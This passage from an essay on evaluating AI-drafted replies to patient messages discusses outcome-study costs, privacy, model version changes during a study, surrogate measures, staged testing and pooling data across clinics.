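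A model can grade 12,000 drafts cheaply, but finding out what happened to the patients takes staff time. Interviewing 300 patients from each of the four score bands would take 400 hours at 20 minutes per interview. Checking hospital records would take less time, but may miss patients who went to a hospital outside the local system.

Linking messages to hospital records also creates a sensitive dataset. The clinics can replace names with codes and run the grader on their own computers, but a message about a rare illness may still identify the person who wrote it. Law firms may also breach confidentiality if they show a client's file to outside reviewers. They could instead use lawyers from the same firm who had no part in the case, but those reviewers would be less independent.

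Delay matters more when the AI system keeps changing. If its developer replaces the model after four months, the clinics have two smaller studies instead of one. Running the new model on old messages wouldn't solve this, because it would produce new drafts and scores but no new outcomes, since patients acted on the old replies. The clinics could ask the developer to keep one version available for the whole study, though this may mean using an inferior model for longer. Otherwise, they should record which version wrote each draft and check whether the relationship between score and outcome looks similar for both versions.

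These difficulties lead many researchers to accept intermediate evidence, at least for a time. Thomas and colleagues argue that a simpler evaluation with acceptable validity may be more useful than an ideal one that nobody can afford to run. They suggest using several measures with different flaws, since an improvement on most of them is more likely to be real. In medicine, Weir and Taylor recommend that regulators use conditional approval more, where a drug is approved based on a surrogate and later trials test its effect on patients' health.

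*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing in stages, so that developers pay for outcome studies only where cheaper evidence can't answer the question. Its example is a study by Bean and colleagues, in which models working alone succeeded 95% of the time and people using them succeeded 34% of the time. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with patients' own messages lowered the models' success to 83%, and allowing a conversation lowered it to 64%. A better benchmark could reveal those 31 points of the 61-point gap. Raman and colleagues attribute the other 30 to what people did with the answers, which no benchmark could measure. The split comes from one study, and they don't expect the same numbers elsewhere.

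In their view, the clinics could rely on the quality of the advice if the clinics had shown that patients nearly always follow it. That seems reasonable where other evidence already connects the advice to health. We already know that a tenfold overdose is dangerous, so a criterion about doses needs only an accurate grader, not a new trial. A criterion that rewards listing more possible diagnoses has no such support. A longer list might help patients, frighten them or hide the advice they most need.

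Manyara and colleagues advise trial teams to consider collecting the outcome that matters even when a trial is too small to give a clear answer about it, because later researchers can combine data from several trials. The clinics could do the same by using the AI system for low-risk messages first and recording scores, corrections and hospital visits in the same format as other clinics. Ten such groups of clinics, each following 12,000 patients, could then combine data on 120,000 patients.
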